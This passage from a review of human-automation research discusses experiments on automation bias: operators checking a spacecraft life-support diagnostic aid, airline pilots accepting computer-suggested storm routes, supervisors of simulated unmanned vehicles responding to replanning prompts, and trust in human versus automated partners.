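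In an invented, simplified example, AFIRA reports a defective pressure sensor, and three readings would confirm it: the nitrogen flow, the nitrogen tank level and the graph of cabin pressure. If only the sensor is defective, nitrogen should be flowing at its standard rate, whereas a much lower flow would suggest a blocked valve. An operator who opens the graph and the flow before ordering the repair scores 2/3, or 67%, and checking the tank level afterwards doesn't raise her score. An operator who opens all three before ordering the repair scores 100%, even if she barely glances at them.

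The group also used a broader score, which counted every reading relevant to a diagnosis, including those the operator didn't strictly need. If two oxygen readings would also have been useful in the example, the operator who made the complete check would score only 3/5, or 60%. The two scores are therefore not comparable, and a low score on the broader measure may mean the operator worked efficiently.

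The Berlin measure defines a complete check, which is half of the standard that Moray and Inagaki had asked for. It does not establish whether a complete check is worth the operator's time.

### Seeing the aid fail before it matters

*Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) tested a way to get people to check an aid's diagnoses more. Twenty-four people learned to run the simulation with a diagnostic aid. Some saw the aid fail a few times during training, while the others were only told that it could. Later, everyone worked with the aid until it gave a wrong diagnosis.

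The people who had seen the aid fail checked its diagnoses significantly more thoroughly, though still not completely. According to Manzey and colleagues, when the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of the participants followed it, which would be five of the 24. These five had generally checked less than the others.

The experiment is good evidence that encountering failures makes people check more, but it was too small to show that the extra checking prevents errors. If the two groups were equal in size, a split of four errors to one could easily have occurred by chance, and only a split of five to none would have been significant at the usual 5% level.

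Manzey and colleagues later ran a larger test with 88 engineering students, in four groups of 22. The aid gave two of the groups a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session. It then gave every group either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a final wrong one. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had already reported this experiment in *Misuse of automation* in 2010, so the two papers are not independent evidence. *Misuse of automation* adds that the students practised for about four hours, had to pass a 45-minute test the next day, and were warned to always check AFIRA's diagnosis before confirming it.

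| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, after an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The earlier failure seems to have helped, although an exact test on the totals gives a *p*-value of about 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. A fifth of the students who received only the warning still followed a wrong diagnosis.

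In the two groups that worked for the longer time, students who had met a failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings for correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. A small difference in this average can correspond to a much larger difference in how many checks were incomplete. If every fault needed three readings and students never skipped more than one, those who had met a failure would have made an incomplete check about once in 13 diagnoses, and the others about once in four.

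An early failure sharply reduced the students' trust in AFIRA, and trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking stayed nearly perfect throughout. A supervisor relying on the students' reported trust would have wrongly expected them to check less as their trust recovered.

Onnasch and Wickens (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, link over-reliance to a long period of good performance before the first failure. The table shows no such effect. Fewer students erred after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, but the 20 diagnoses took only two hours. An operator whose aid has been right for two years has much stronger grounds to stop checking.

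The training results also seem to conflict with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review Manzey wrote with Raja Parasuraman, which concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The two are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two students who had already seen AFIRA fail that day still followed its next wrong diagnosis.

AutoCAMS also gives unusually good feedback. Operators who ordered the wrong repair saw a red light a minute later, so they could not mistake a failure of the aid for a success. A doctor or loan officer who accepts bad advice may never find out, and would learn much less from the same number of failures.

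### Which failures people learn from

An aid like AFIRA raises the alarm and names the cause of a fault, and it can fail at either. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, also from 2008, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained people on failures of the alarm. For half of the participants, AFIRA missed two of the ten faults in training. The rest were only told that it might fail. Of the 24 engineering students who took part, 23 followed the instructions closely enough for their results to count.

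In the test, AFIRA handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Among the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice the fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had met missed alarms in training. When AFIRA missed another fault soon afterwards, the rates were nearly equal, at 22% and 18%. The students who had only heard the warning had apparently learned about as much from one missed alarm in the test as the others had from two in training.

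The training made no difference on the last fault, for which AFIRA gave a wrong diagnosis. In both groups, students opened about 60% of the relevant readings, on the broader of the two scores, and 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis. They had learned that AFIRA could fail to report a fault, but had not concluded that it could also misdiagnose one.

The reverse also seems to hold. Bahner and colleagues cite a 2006 report from the Berlin group in which students who had met wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not look around more while AFIRA was silent. The report may be an early account of the experiment with 24 people described above. Muir and Moray, by contrast, found in 1996 that distrust spreads from one function of a system to another. If the Berlin results are right, a training course has to include every important kind of failure, because showing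 that the aid is fallible in general would not be enough.

It is harder to explain why 74% of people followed a wrong diagnosis in the missed-alarm experiment and 21% did in a very similar one. Nobody in the missed-alarm experiment had met a wrong diagnosis before, which explains some of the gap. But the other experiment included a group of 12 who had only heard a warning, and even if that group made all five errors, its rate would be 42%, still well below 74%. Each participant faced just one wrong diagnosis, at the end, so the rate depends heavily on which fault the researchers chose and how plausible the wrong answer was. Comparisons between groups within an experiment are much safer to rely on than the percentages themselves.

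### When the aid also does the repair

In another experiment, Manzey and colleagues varied how much of the job the aid took over. They randomly assigned 56 engineering students to four groups of 14. The first group had no aid. For the second, AFIRA gave only a diagnosis. For the third, it also listed what to do, and for the fourth, it carried out the whole procedure as soon as the operator confirmed the diagnosis. Everyone worked for five 40-minute blocks, with six faults in each. The groups with an aid had it only in the middle three blocks, and at the end of the fourth block AFIRA misdiagnosed a seventh fault.

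On the faults that AFIRA diagnosed correctly, the students with an aid chose the right first repair almost every time and kept the oxygen level in range for longer. Those without an aid chose the right first repair about 91% of the time. The aid that did everything helped most.

Students in the aided groups checked more thoroughly than the researchers had expected. They opened 93.5% of the necessary readings on average, and this share did not fall over two hours. They gradually stopped opening relevant readings that they didn't strictly need, which Manzey and colleagues reasonably regard as learning to check more efficiently, although it would have looked like growing complacency if the researchers had used only the broader score, which counts all relevant readings.

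The exception was the group whose aid did everything, which completed fewer of the necessary steps than the other groups when checking the most complex faults. These students generally opened the readings but skipped the interventions needed to distinguish the two similar faults. They were also the only aided students who never had to operate the controls after ordering a repair, and Manzey and colleagues suggest that this habit of not using the controls carried over into their checks.

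The aids then gave a wrong diagnosis. Six of the 14 students who had only a diagnosis followed it, as did seven of those who also had a list of actions and five of those whose aid did everything. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Without an aid, 13 of 14 students identified the same fault correctly.

In two earlier experiments that Manzey and colleagues describe, however, wrong advice did more damage when the aid recommended an action than when it only described the situation. Sarter and Schroeder tested pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft, and Rovira and colleagues tested people making command decisions. The Berlin groups had less reason to differ, because their aids all supplied the same diagnosis and the error was in that diagnosis. With 14 people in each group, the Berlin experiment could also have missed a moderate difference.

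In a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, operators even checked more with the most automated aid. That aid waited a fixed time before starting a repair so the operator could veto it. Operators couldn't speed up the repair by agreeing early, so checking during the wait didn't delay it. In the 2012 experiment, operators who confirmed quickly got the repair sooner.

### Looking at the evidence without taking it in

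If people follow wrong diagnoses because they don't check, the ones who follow them should have incomplete scores. Many did not.

| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Of these, had opened every necessary reading |
|---|---|---|
| Missed alarms in training | 74% of 23 | about 20% |
| Three kinds of aid | 18 of 42 | 11 |
| Early failure or none | 11 of 88 | 5 |

In the experiment with three kinds of aid, 35 students made a complete check, which is a perfect score, and 24 students rejected the wrong diagnosis. Even if all 24 had made a complete check, only 69% of the students with perfect scores noticed that AFIRA was wrong, although they were trained and were looking at readings that flatly contradicted it. In the experiment with 88 students, the corresponding upper limit is 77 of 82, or 94%.

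To explain why some students missed AFIRA's error, Manzey and colleagues first compared how long people spent on each reading. While AFIRA was right, the students who later caught the error took as long as those who missed it. When AFIRA was wrong, only the students who caught the error slowed down. The researchers inferred that the others had kept checking the readings but were no longer paying attention to them.

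The timing alone doesn't establish that slowing down helped students notice AFIRA's error. The clock ran until the student ordered a repair, and anyone who saw that AFIRA was wrong then had to work out the right answer from the readings. Students may have slowed down because they had already noticed the error.

In the experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Of the 11 who accepted it, six had checked it incompletely. The other five had opened everything, but only one of them could report the contradictory readings correctly, and he gave no clear reason for ignoring them. Another could not recall how two readings were related. The remaining three said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, when it had been much lower.

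These students reported a standard flow, as AFIRA's incorrect diagnosis predicted, instead of the reading on the screen. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings they had opened.

This is stronger evidence than the timing, but it comes from four people, who may not have remembered accurately what they noticed. A student might have noticed the low flow, missed its importance, and then recalled a normal value because that fit the decision she had just made. The students who rejected the diagnosis also had more reason to remember the flow, since it had shown them that AFIRA was wrong. The students who accepted the diagnosis opened the reading but did not use it, whether or not they noticed the low flow.

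To check a diagnosis effectively, an operator has to open the reading, take in its value, know what value the diagnosis implies and notice if the two values differ. The score records only the first of these steps, as would any workplace rule that counts clicks or signatures as verification. Bainbridge's objection to logs suggests that having operators type in each value would test only a little more. It would be more informative to ask an operator, before she opens the flow meter, what it should show if the aid is right.

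A low score also doesn't prove that someone will accept a wrong diagnosis. The 44 students who had encountered no earlier failure skipped some readings, but 35 of them still caught the final error. One reading can be enough to expose a wrong diagnosis, even when it takes three to confirm a correct one.

In the model at the beginning of this report, *d* is the share of errors an operator catches. These results mean that *d* can be low even when she appears to check everything. Instructions to check more raise *c*, the share of outputs she checks, but if the additional checks are inattentive, they take time and catch almost no errors.

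### What checking costs

Checking the diagnoses improved accuracy in the experiment with three kinds of aid. AFIRA diagnosed 18 of 19 faults correctly, so an operator who accepted every diagnosis would have been right 94.7% of the time. Students with an aid got nearly all of those 18 right, and 57% of them also rejected the wrong diagnosis, for an overall accuracy of about 97.7%. Students without an aid were right about 91% of the time. Person and aid together did better than either alone, mainly because the students almost never overruled a correct diagnosis.

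From the same figures, we can estimate how often an aid could be wrong before people would do better without it. If AFIRA has an error rate of *e* and people always follow it when it is right, their accuracy is 1 − 0.43*e*. This falls to 91% when *e* is about 0.21, or one wrong diagnosis in five. The true threshold may be higher, because people would probably check more carefully long before an aid became that unreliable.

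Other tasks have given a less favourable result. A more recent paper with the same main title, *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure*, reports two visual search experiments in which person and aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone. People must have overruled good advice more often than they corrected bad advice. In AutoCAMS, a trained operator could check a diagnosis by looking up a few numbers. Someone judging whether a blurred shape is a target may still be unsure however often she looks, so her checking is less useful.

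Checking also takes time. With the aid that did everything, students ordered the repair an average of 20.9 seconds after the alarm, compared with about 28 seconds with the other two aids. Manzey and colleagues attribute the difference to quicker acceptance of the diagnosis. Some of the difference may come from mouse work, because the faster group only had to confirm the repair, while the others had to find it in a menu.

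Whether the time is well spent depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a check takes ten seconds and exposes 70% of wrong diagnoses, and that a wrong repair wastes only the 60 seconds it takes. The operator needs a fresh diagnosis in either case. Checking then saves time on average if

60 × 0.7 × *e* > 10

that is, if the aid is wrong about one time in four or more. AFIRA was wrong one time in 19. An operator who cared only about speed should have accepted every diagnosis, and doing so would not have been complacent. In a real capsule, a wrong repair could cost much more than a minute, and the balance would shift towards checking.

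Guarding against missed alarms takes more work, because the operator has to keep looking when nothing seems to be wrong. Before a fault occurred, trained students in the missed-alarm experiment opened 19 readings a minute and untrained students opened 14. That difference adds nearly 280 clicks for every hour without a fault.

The workload results are more encouraging. Students rated the work as less demanding with an aid than without one, even though they checked most of its diagnoses. The students whose aid did everything reported the largest drop in workload, and their records of carbon dioxide improved as soon as they got the aid. In the experiment with 88 students, the early failure led to more complete checks without significantly increasing the time spent on each diagnosis.

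### When the aid is gone

In the last block of the experiment with three kinds of aid, the students diagnosed and repaired faults by hand again. Their diagnoses were as accurate as in the first block, and faster. They had still improved with practice despite using an aid for two hours, perhaps because checking a diagnosis uses much of the knowledge needed to make one.

In manual control, however, students who had carried out the repairs themselves, with or without a list of actions, kept the oxygen in range better than they had at the beginning. Those whose aid had made the repairs did slightly worse than before, and their workload ratings rose the most. The researchers call the evidence weak, and the difference reached significance when they combined the two groups that had made their own repairs and compared them with the third. But the result fits what Endsley and Kaber found about automated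 actions, and it makes sense, since people kept the skill they went on using but didn't develop the one they had left to the aid.

Lorenz and colleagues had found the opposite in their 2002 experiment. The people with the most automated aid coped best after it failed completely, and they had also spent the most time checking its diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues caution that practice and unequal time pressure make that result hard to interpret. Still, it suggests that what an operator does while the aid is working may matter as much as how much the aid does.

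*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared losing an aid with being misled by one. Participants ran a similar environmental-control simulation with an aid that was right several times in a row and then, without warning, gave either no advice or wrong advice. Those who got no advice took longer to diagnose the fault and were somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

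This work, by a largely American team, supports the Berlin group's finding that a wrong diagnosis can mislead people who are able to diagnose the fault themselves. An operator given a wrong diagnosis may not realize that she needs to make her own, as she would if she had been given none. Some of the Berlin students didn't realize it even with the contradictory reading open in front of them. Wickens and colleagues recommend that aids indicate when they are less confident. That would help operators see which diagnoses to check slowly and attentively, provided the aid's confidence is lower when it is wrong.

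## Replanning: accepting or rejecting a computer's plan

The Berlin students could check a diagnosis against readings that already existed. A plan is harder to check because its quality depends on what happens next, and several plans may be acceptable. Two groups of experiments on computer-made plans seem to favour opposite styles. In one difficult case, airline pilots who drew their own routes were less likely to end up on a dangerous route than pilots to whom the computer had suggested it. But people supervising unmanned vehicles did better if they followed a computer's prompts to replan than if they ignored them.

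### Three tools for changing a route

Airline crews often change their route during a flight, for example to avoid a storm. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave this job to 30 airline pilots who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. A computer displayed routes on a map with the current weather and a forecast for one hour ahead. It also calculated the fuel, arrival time and most economical altitudes for each route.

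The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions. In the sketching version, the pilot built a route by clicking on one navigation point after another. The second version added a route finder. The pilot could set maximum levels of turbulence and rain and request the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had both functions and also displayed a suggested route at the start of each case, with the limits set to no turbulence and no rain.

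All the pilots worked through the same four cases in the same order. The session lasted three hours, about half of it training, so they had roughly 20 minutes for each case.

The route finder treated the forecast as certain. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, use "brittleness" to describe how such systems can fail in situations their designers did not anticipate. The usual safeguard is to involve a person who can apply their own expertise. The group tested this safeguard with pilots. It also ran an identical experiment, described in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, with 27 airline dispatchers, who help plan routes from the ground.

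### A route between two thunderstorms

The third case was designed to produce a bad suggestion. The aircraft had left Cheyenne for San Antonio two minutes earlier, and thunderstorms were scattered across a large area ahead. Some reached 43,000 feet, while the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000.

With the strictest limits, the route finder proposed going east, through a gap between two severe storms. If the pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain, it proposed a western route. The automatic version used the strictest limits, so pilots using it saw the eastern route first.

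That route met the limits only if the forecast was right. Summer thunderstorms in Texas are volatile, and the two storms could have grown together. As an invented example, suppose the forecast puts the storms 40 miles apart, and the error in the position of each facing edge has a standard deviation of 15 miles. If the errors are normal and independent, the gap has about a 17% chance of being narrower than 20 miles. The route finder used only the forecast gap. ALLY had a similar limitation when it rejected a contact without testing a short delay.

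Four of the ten pilots with the automatic version chose the eastern route, as did three of those who could request a route and one of those who only sketched. Layton and colleagues stress that a design could lead 40% of pilots to a poor plan. But the difference between one in ten and four in ten could easily be due to chance (an exact test gives *p* ≈ 0.30). The pilots had also received good suggestions in the first two cases, which may have made them more willing to accept the third.

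Some pilots who accepted the computer's suggestion had actively considered an alternative. Several with the automatic version worked out a western route but rejected it for a single fault, moderate turbulence at some altitudes along its last third. They had no other alternative, so they went back to the computer's eastern route without asking what would happen there if the forecast was wrong. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

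The sketcher who chose the eastern route did so without seeing a suggestion that could have misled him. He picked each navigation point by comparing it with its neighbours, and these choices led him east before he had compared the two directions overall. He too said afterwards that west was clearly better. Another sketcher went east around the entire storm system, using 24% more fuel than the western route required. Planning by hand kept most pilots out of the gap but did not ensure a good plan.

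### What a suggestion does to the search for alternatives

Evidence that a suggestion narrows people's thinking comes mainly from the first case, a flight from Portland to the Chicago area with a line of storms ahead. All 30 pilots went north of the storms. Nine of the ten pilots in each group with a route finder took exactly the route it proposed, while only two sketchers chose that route. Six sketchers stayed farther north, leaving more room in case the storms moved.

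Layton and colleagues trace this caution to one navigation point, where the pilot could either turn towards the destination or continue north of the storms. Pilots who sketched their own routes had to choose the next leg there, so they enlarged that part of the map and saw how close the turn would bring them to the forecast storms. Most pilots with a ready-made route had no reason to examine that turn and viewed the route on the national map, where it looked fine.

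For this reason, Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. Sketching made pilots ask a useful question at the right moment, whatever their general attitude to computers. The researchers had not predicted this result; they had overlooked the uncertainty in the first case, much as their pilots did.

The table gives the number of pilots in each group of ten who worked out routes in more than one general direction, such as both north and south of a storm.

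| Case | Sketching only | Route on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Chicago area | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Total, out of 40 | 23 | 13 | 22 |

Pilots with the automatic version explored less than sketchers in the first two cases and more in the last two, so the totals don't support a general rule that an early suggestion narrows exploration. The count may overstate exploration with the automatic version, because those pilots started with one route already on the screen. If that route counted, they needed to draw only one more in another direction, while a sketcher had to draw both.

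The experiment also provides little guidance on when to show a suggestion. In the first case, pilots who requested a route after looking at the weather behaved almost exactly like those who received one immediately. In the third, they accepted the bad route nearly as often. Having a finished route to judge seems to have mattered more than seeing it early.

Layton and colleagues proposed that the computer show the best route in each direction, so the pilot would have to compare routes. They warned that people might then fixate on the routes displayed and miss a better one. They did not test this design.

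### When the suggestion was better

In the second case, headwinds meant the southern route used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer than the northern one. Four of the ten sketchers went south, three of them without looking at the wind map. Nine of the ten pilots who could request a route went north, as did all ten with the automatic version.

Automatic suggestions therefore prevented about four inefficient choices in ten in this case, but may have added about three dangerous ones in ten in the Texas case. Whether to provide them depends on how often the computer makes a dangerous suggestion and how much worse danger is than delay. Let *s* be the share of cases in which the suggestion is dangerous, and let a dangerous route be *H* times as costly as an inefficient one. If all the other cases resemble the second, suggestions do more good than harm while

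0.4(1 − *s*) > 0.3*sH*

If *H* is 10, the suggestions are worthwhile as long as fewer than about one in eight is dangerous. If *H* is 100, the limit falls to about one in 76. These limits are based on data from ten pilots per version, so their exact values are unreliable, but they show why following a planner that is nearly always right may still be a bad choice when its rare mistakes are severe.

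It isn't always possible to say which plan is right. In the fourth case, a southern route around an isolated storm used about 2% more fuel than the northern one and took three minutes longer, but the storm was moving north-east. A third of the pilots thought the extra distance from the storm was worth the added fuel and time. Layton and colleagues saw no objective way to settle such differences. A pilot who rejects a computer's plan may have a different view of acceptable risk, so agreement with the computer is a poor measure of judgement.

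### Supervising four vehicles at once

Mary Cummings's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the experiments that seem to favour following the computer. One operator supervised a simulated helicopter, fixed-wing aircraft, boat and armed aircraft as they searched for moving targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. The operator identified each target, approved weapon launches, answered text messages and could order a search of any area that looked promising.

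Cummings, How and colleagues, in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, explain how the planner divided the work. Each vehicle bid for tasks according to how much they would improve its own schedule, and the highest bidder got the task. The planner could assign ten tasks to four vehicles in less than a second. It also kept a map of where undiscovered targets might be. If a vehicle viewed a fraction *f* of a map square that had a probability *p* of containing a target, the new probability was

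*p*(1 − *f*)

If a square had a 20% chance of containing a target, that chance would therefore fall to 5% after a vehicle had viewed three-quarters of the square. Vehicles with spare time flew towards the squares where they were most likely to find a target. However, the calculation grew exponentially with path length, so the planner looked only four turning points ahead. This limit could keep a vehicle searching nearby squares while a more promising area lay out of range, which was one reason to let the operator add her own searches.

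The vehicles could exchange tasks, but they could not start a new set of tasks until the operator approved it. When the planner had a better schedule, a button turned green and a sound played. Pressing the button opened a screen that compared the current schedule with the proposed one. The operator could accept the proposal, keep the old schedule or try adding tasks to see whether they fitted. In these studies, "replanning" means opening this comparison, whatever the operator then decides.

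### Operators who followed the prompts

*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) mainly examined how often the planner should prompt operators. Thirty-one operators each ran three ten-minute missions, with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, and could also replan whenever they liked. Rapid replanning raised their workload and led to worse results.

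A calculation with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose each comparison takes 12 seconds and the operator's other duties fill 35% of her time. She would be busy 45% of the time with prompts every 120 seconds, about 62% with prompts every 45 seconds, and 75% with prompts every 30 seconds. The group's earlier research had found that performance can drop sharply when operators are busy more than 70% of the time. With other figures, more frequent prompts would still take up more of her time.

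In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) also sorted the operators by how they responded to the planner's prompts. Nine "consenters" looked at new schedules when prompted. The other 22 ignored the prompts or followed them only some of the time, although everyone had been told to respond. The consenters performed significantly better and had a lower workload than operators who ignored the prompts. About 35% of all participants found the planner frustrating.

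Cummings and colleagues concluded that operators who ignore prompts and replan rapidly on their own initiative make more work for themselves and prevent the vehicles from performing as well as they could. Some of the weaker operators were therefore doing more than the consenters, because they chose when to intervene and did so too often.

The researchers set the rate of the prompts, so the experiment is good evidence that prompting people too often does harm. It is weaker evidence about working style, because the operators chose whether to follow the prompts. Consenters had more video game experience than average and no military experience, while participants with military experience tended to view unmanned vehicles negatively. As with the cadets who used ALLY, skill may explain both the style and the results.

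### Following a prompt without accepting the plan

The consenters looked passive in letting the planner determine when they reviewed the schedule, but they still made the decisions themselves and changed its proposals about a third of the time.

Cummings, How and colleagues compared them with a truly passive operator. One person completed 27 missions following a fixed rule: open the comparison at every prompt, accept the proposed schedule and never add a search. This person usually responded in less than half a second.

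The consenters searched up to 30% more of the area when prompts came every 30 or 45 seconds, but had no clear advantage at 120 seconds. They found 20% to 50% more targets at every interval. Their involvement made no measurable difference to tracking, which the planner already did well, or to the number of hostile targets destroyed. The last result is a little surprising, since they found more targets, but having only one armed aircraft may have limited how many could be destroyed.

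So operators improved the results when they could use their own judgment about where a lost target might have gone or when an area was worth searching again. They could not calculate four vehicles' schedules faster than the planner.

The comparison overstates how much an ordinary operator would add. The researchers used only the nine consenters because that group had performed best. They left out the other 22 operators, so the comparison doesn't show whether those 22 did better or worse than the planner with no human guidance.

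It also doesn't separate the effect of changing schedules from the effect of adding searches. The obedient operator did neither, while the consenters could do both. Perhaps most of the consenters' advantage came from sending vehicles to new areas, and their schedule changes achieved little. A third condition, in which people could add searches but had to accept every schedule, would have separated the two effects.

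### Letting operators set the interval

If the right number of prompts depends on the person, an obvious solution is to let each operator choose. Clare and colleagues gave 29 operators a dial that set the time between prompts from one second to six minutes. Operators could also turn the prompts off. Each operator ran three 15-minute missions, with the dial initially set to 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

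Operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions, but its starting value influenced the settings they chose. The median of their average settings was 30 seconds when they started at 30, 45 when they started at 45, and about 93 when they started at 120. Workload had differed between the three conditions when the prompts were fixed, but it did not differ when operators had the dial, so the dial seems to have helped people control how busy they were.

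It did not improve performance overall. Missions that started at 30 seconds had the worst results for finding and tracking targets, and those that started at 45 seconds had the best for destroying hostile ones. Yet the settings people chose did not correlate significantly with any measure of performance.

These results don't fit well with the idea that too much replanning was the cause, because operators opened the comparison about equally often, on average, whichever value they started with. The extra alerts may have distracted them even when they didn't respond. Alternatively, the missions may have differed in difficulty, although the researchers considered the three scenarios each operator played similarly hard. If each starting value always came with the same scenario, an easier scenario could have produced the difference.

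An earlier paper by Maere, Clare and Cummings, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, reports that more replanning led to more targets destroyed but worse tracking. The 2012 paper does not repeat this finding. The two papers don't necessarily conflict, because the dial setting and the actual rate of replanning were only loosely related (a correlation of about 0.33). But the earlier paper treats replanning as the cause of these results, although operators chose how often to replan.

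The trade-off has a plausible explanation. New tasks waited until the operator approved a schedule, so frequent approvals would send the armed aircraft to its targets sooner, but each new schedule could also take vehicles away from targets they would otherwise have revisited. If so, the best rate of replanning depends on whether losing track of a target matters more than destroying one quickly.

Frequent replanning may also harm performance even when the operator is not tired or overloaded. Vehicles searched only in their spare time, and Cummings, How and colleagues suggest that longer replanning intervals gave them more of that time. The obedient operator's vehicles covered more ground as the interval increased, even though that operator spent almost no time on each decision. This explanation is tentative because the overall effect of the interval was not statistically significant.

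### Why the pilots and the vehicle operators needed different styles

The two sets of experiments conflict less than they appear to, because the pilots' problem was accepting a poor plan, while the weaker vehicle operators' was ignoring prompts to look at a new one. A pilot could reject the eastern route and still treat the computer's suggestion as a reason to look at the map again. Similarly, the vehicle operators who followed the prompts did better than an operator who accepted everything.

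Both groups could contribute most where they had information that the planner didn't use. The pilots knew that a forecast might be wrong and had learned from experience how quickly thunderstorms can grow. The vehicle operators received messages about likely targets and could think about areas beyond the planner's short horizon. The operators had no such advantage in tracking, and their involvement there did not improve the results. A person who rejects a plan without knowing anything the planner has left out is likely to make it worse. In the checking model, such a person is as likely to overrule a correct output as a wrong one.

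The time available also affected how much thought a plan deserved. A pilot had about 20 minutes to choose one route, enough to sketch and compare several alternatives. A vehicle operator might receive 20 prompts in ten minutes while targets moved and messages arrived. Examining each schedule as carefully as a pilot examined a route would have left her no time for anything else.

In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) had each operator supervise four simulated aircraft attacking a list of targets, with one of four levels of computer support. The level that predicted when the operator would become overloaded and suggested ways to avoid it produced the worst performance, although the researchers had expected it to help. Seeing the predictions led operators to try to perfect the schedules of all four aircraft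 at once, when they needed only to deal with the next conflict, and the extra work overwhelmed them. Looking ahead had, by contrast, helped the best cadets with ALLY.

Finally, a bad plan could have more serious consequences for the pilot than for the search operator. A mediocre search schedule wasted some flying time, and the operator could replace it at the next prompt. Accepting it and correcting it later often did less harm than delaying to find a better one. A bad route might leave an aircraft between two growing storms with no safe way out, so the pilot had much more reason to check the route before accepting it.

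Some decisions were irreversible even with unmanned vehicles. In the experiment by Mitchell and colleagues, the computer at the highest level of support acted unless the operator objected. This level gave the best results on several measures, but the aircraft also destroyed more friendly targets by mistake. An operator who lets a computer handle the schedule may still need to check every target before an aircraft releases a weapon.

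## Human partners compared with automated ones

The pilots who chose the gap between two storms were following a computer's suggestion, but they might have accepted the same route just as readily from an experienced dispatcher. An experiment without a human adviser can't rule that out. Most research on passive operators also leaves unclear whether people rely on a machine because it is a machine or because they would rely on anyone who did part of the job.

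ALLY's operators also worked with a human assistant, but that person differed from ALLY in many ways besides being human. A better-controlled comparison keeps the partner's behaviour the same and changes only whether the operator believes the partner is human or automated.

### One partner under two labels

*The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000) compared human and automated partners in two experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could control a process themselves or hand it over to automation in one condition and to a supposed human partner in the other. The researchers simulated the human partner, so they could put both kinds of partner in equivalent situations.

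Earlier research with the same kind of plant examined how faults affect delegation to automation. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a University of Illinois thesis, describes four experiments. In the first, a fault affected operators' trust over several trials, even when the fault was brief. The trust that operators report can therefore depend on when they are asked. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) points out that two people can report equal trust at one moment although their trust is changing in different ways.

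Delegation also depends on the operator's self-confidence. Ross (2008) notes in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* that people tend to use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and otherwise keep control. A fault in the automatic controller should therefore lower trust and reduce delegation, while a fault that impairs manual control should lower the operator's self-confidence and increase delegation.

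Lewandowsky and colleagues found that trust and delegation were related in the same way for both kinds of partner, but less strongly for the human one. A simple formula shows what a weaker relationship would mean. Let *T* be the operator's trust in her partner and *S* her self-confidence, both on a ten-point scale, and let *b* be the weight she gives to the difference. Suppose the chance that she delegates is

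1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(*T* − *S*)))

With invented values of *T* = 7 and *S* = 5, she delegates 88% of the time if *b* is 1 and 73% if *b* is 0.5. If a fault then lowers her trust to 4, she delegates 27% and 38% of the time, respectively. An operator with the smaller *b* delegates less to a partner she trusts, but reduces her delegation less after a fault.

Greater loyalty to colleagues is only one possible explanation for this. Operators may find it harder to rate their trust in a stranger than in an automatic controller, and less accurate ratings would also predict delegation less well.

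The second experiment found a clearer difference. Operators' decisions to delegate to a human partner depended heavily on how trustworthy they thought they appeared to that partner, but their decisions to delegate to automation did not. An operator who has just let the temperature drift might keep the controls to prove herself, or give them up to avoid another mistake in front of a colleague, but neither motive applies with an automatic controller. The effect appeared even though the human partner was fictitious, and it could be stronger between colleagues who have shared control-room shifts for years.

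The link between trust and delegation is less secure than textbooks suggest. According to FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, researchers in 2021 repeated a 1996 pasteuriser experiment by Muir and Moray and got results inconsistent with the original. Muir and Moray studied a different question from Lewandowsky's, so the failed replication does not refute the comparison of human and automated partners, but it is a reason to repeat that comparison.

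Labelling a partner as human or machine may also affect people's confidence in their own judgement. PsyPost's *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* describes an experiment in which 14 adults judged which of two displays of dots moved closer to vertical. They rated their confidence, saw the answer of a supposed human or computer partner, and could then switch to it. Believing that the partner was a machine lowered their confidence even when they were right. If plant operators react the same way, they will delegate more to a machine for a reason unrelated to how well it works, but such a small experiment on judging dots is weak evidence that they do.

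### With an aid and without one

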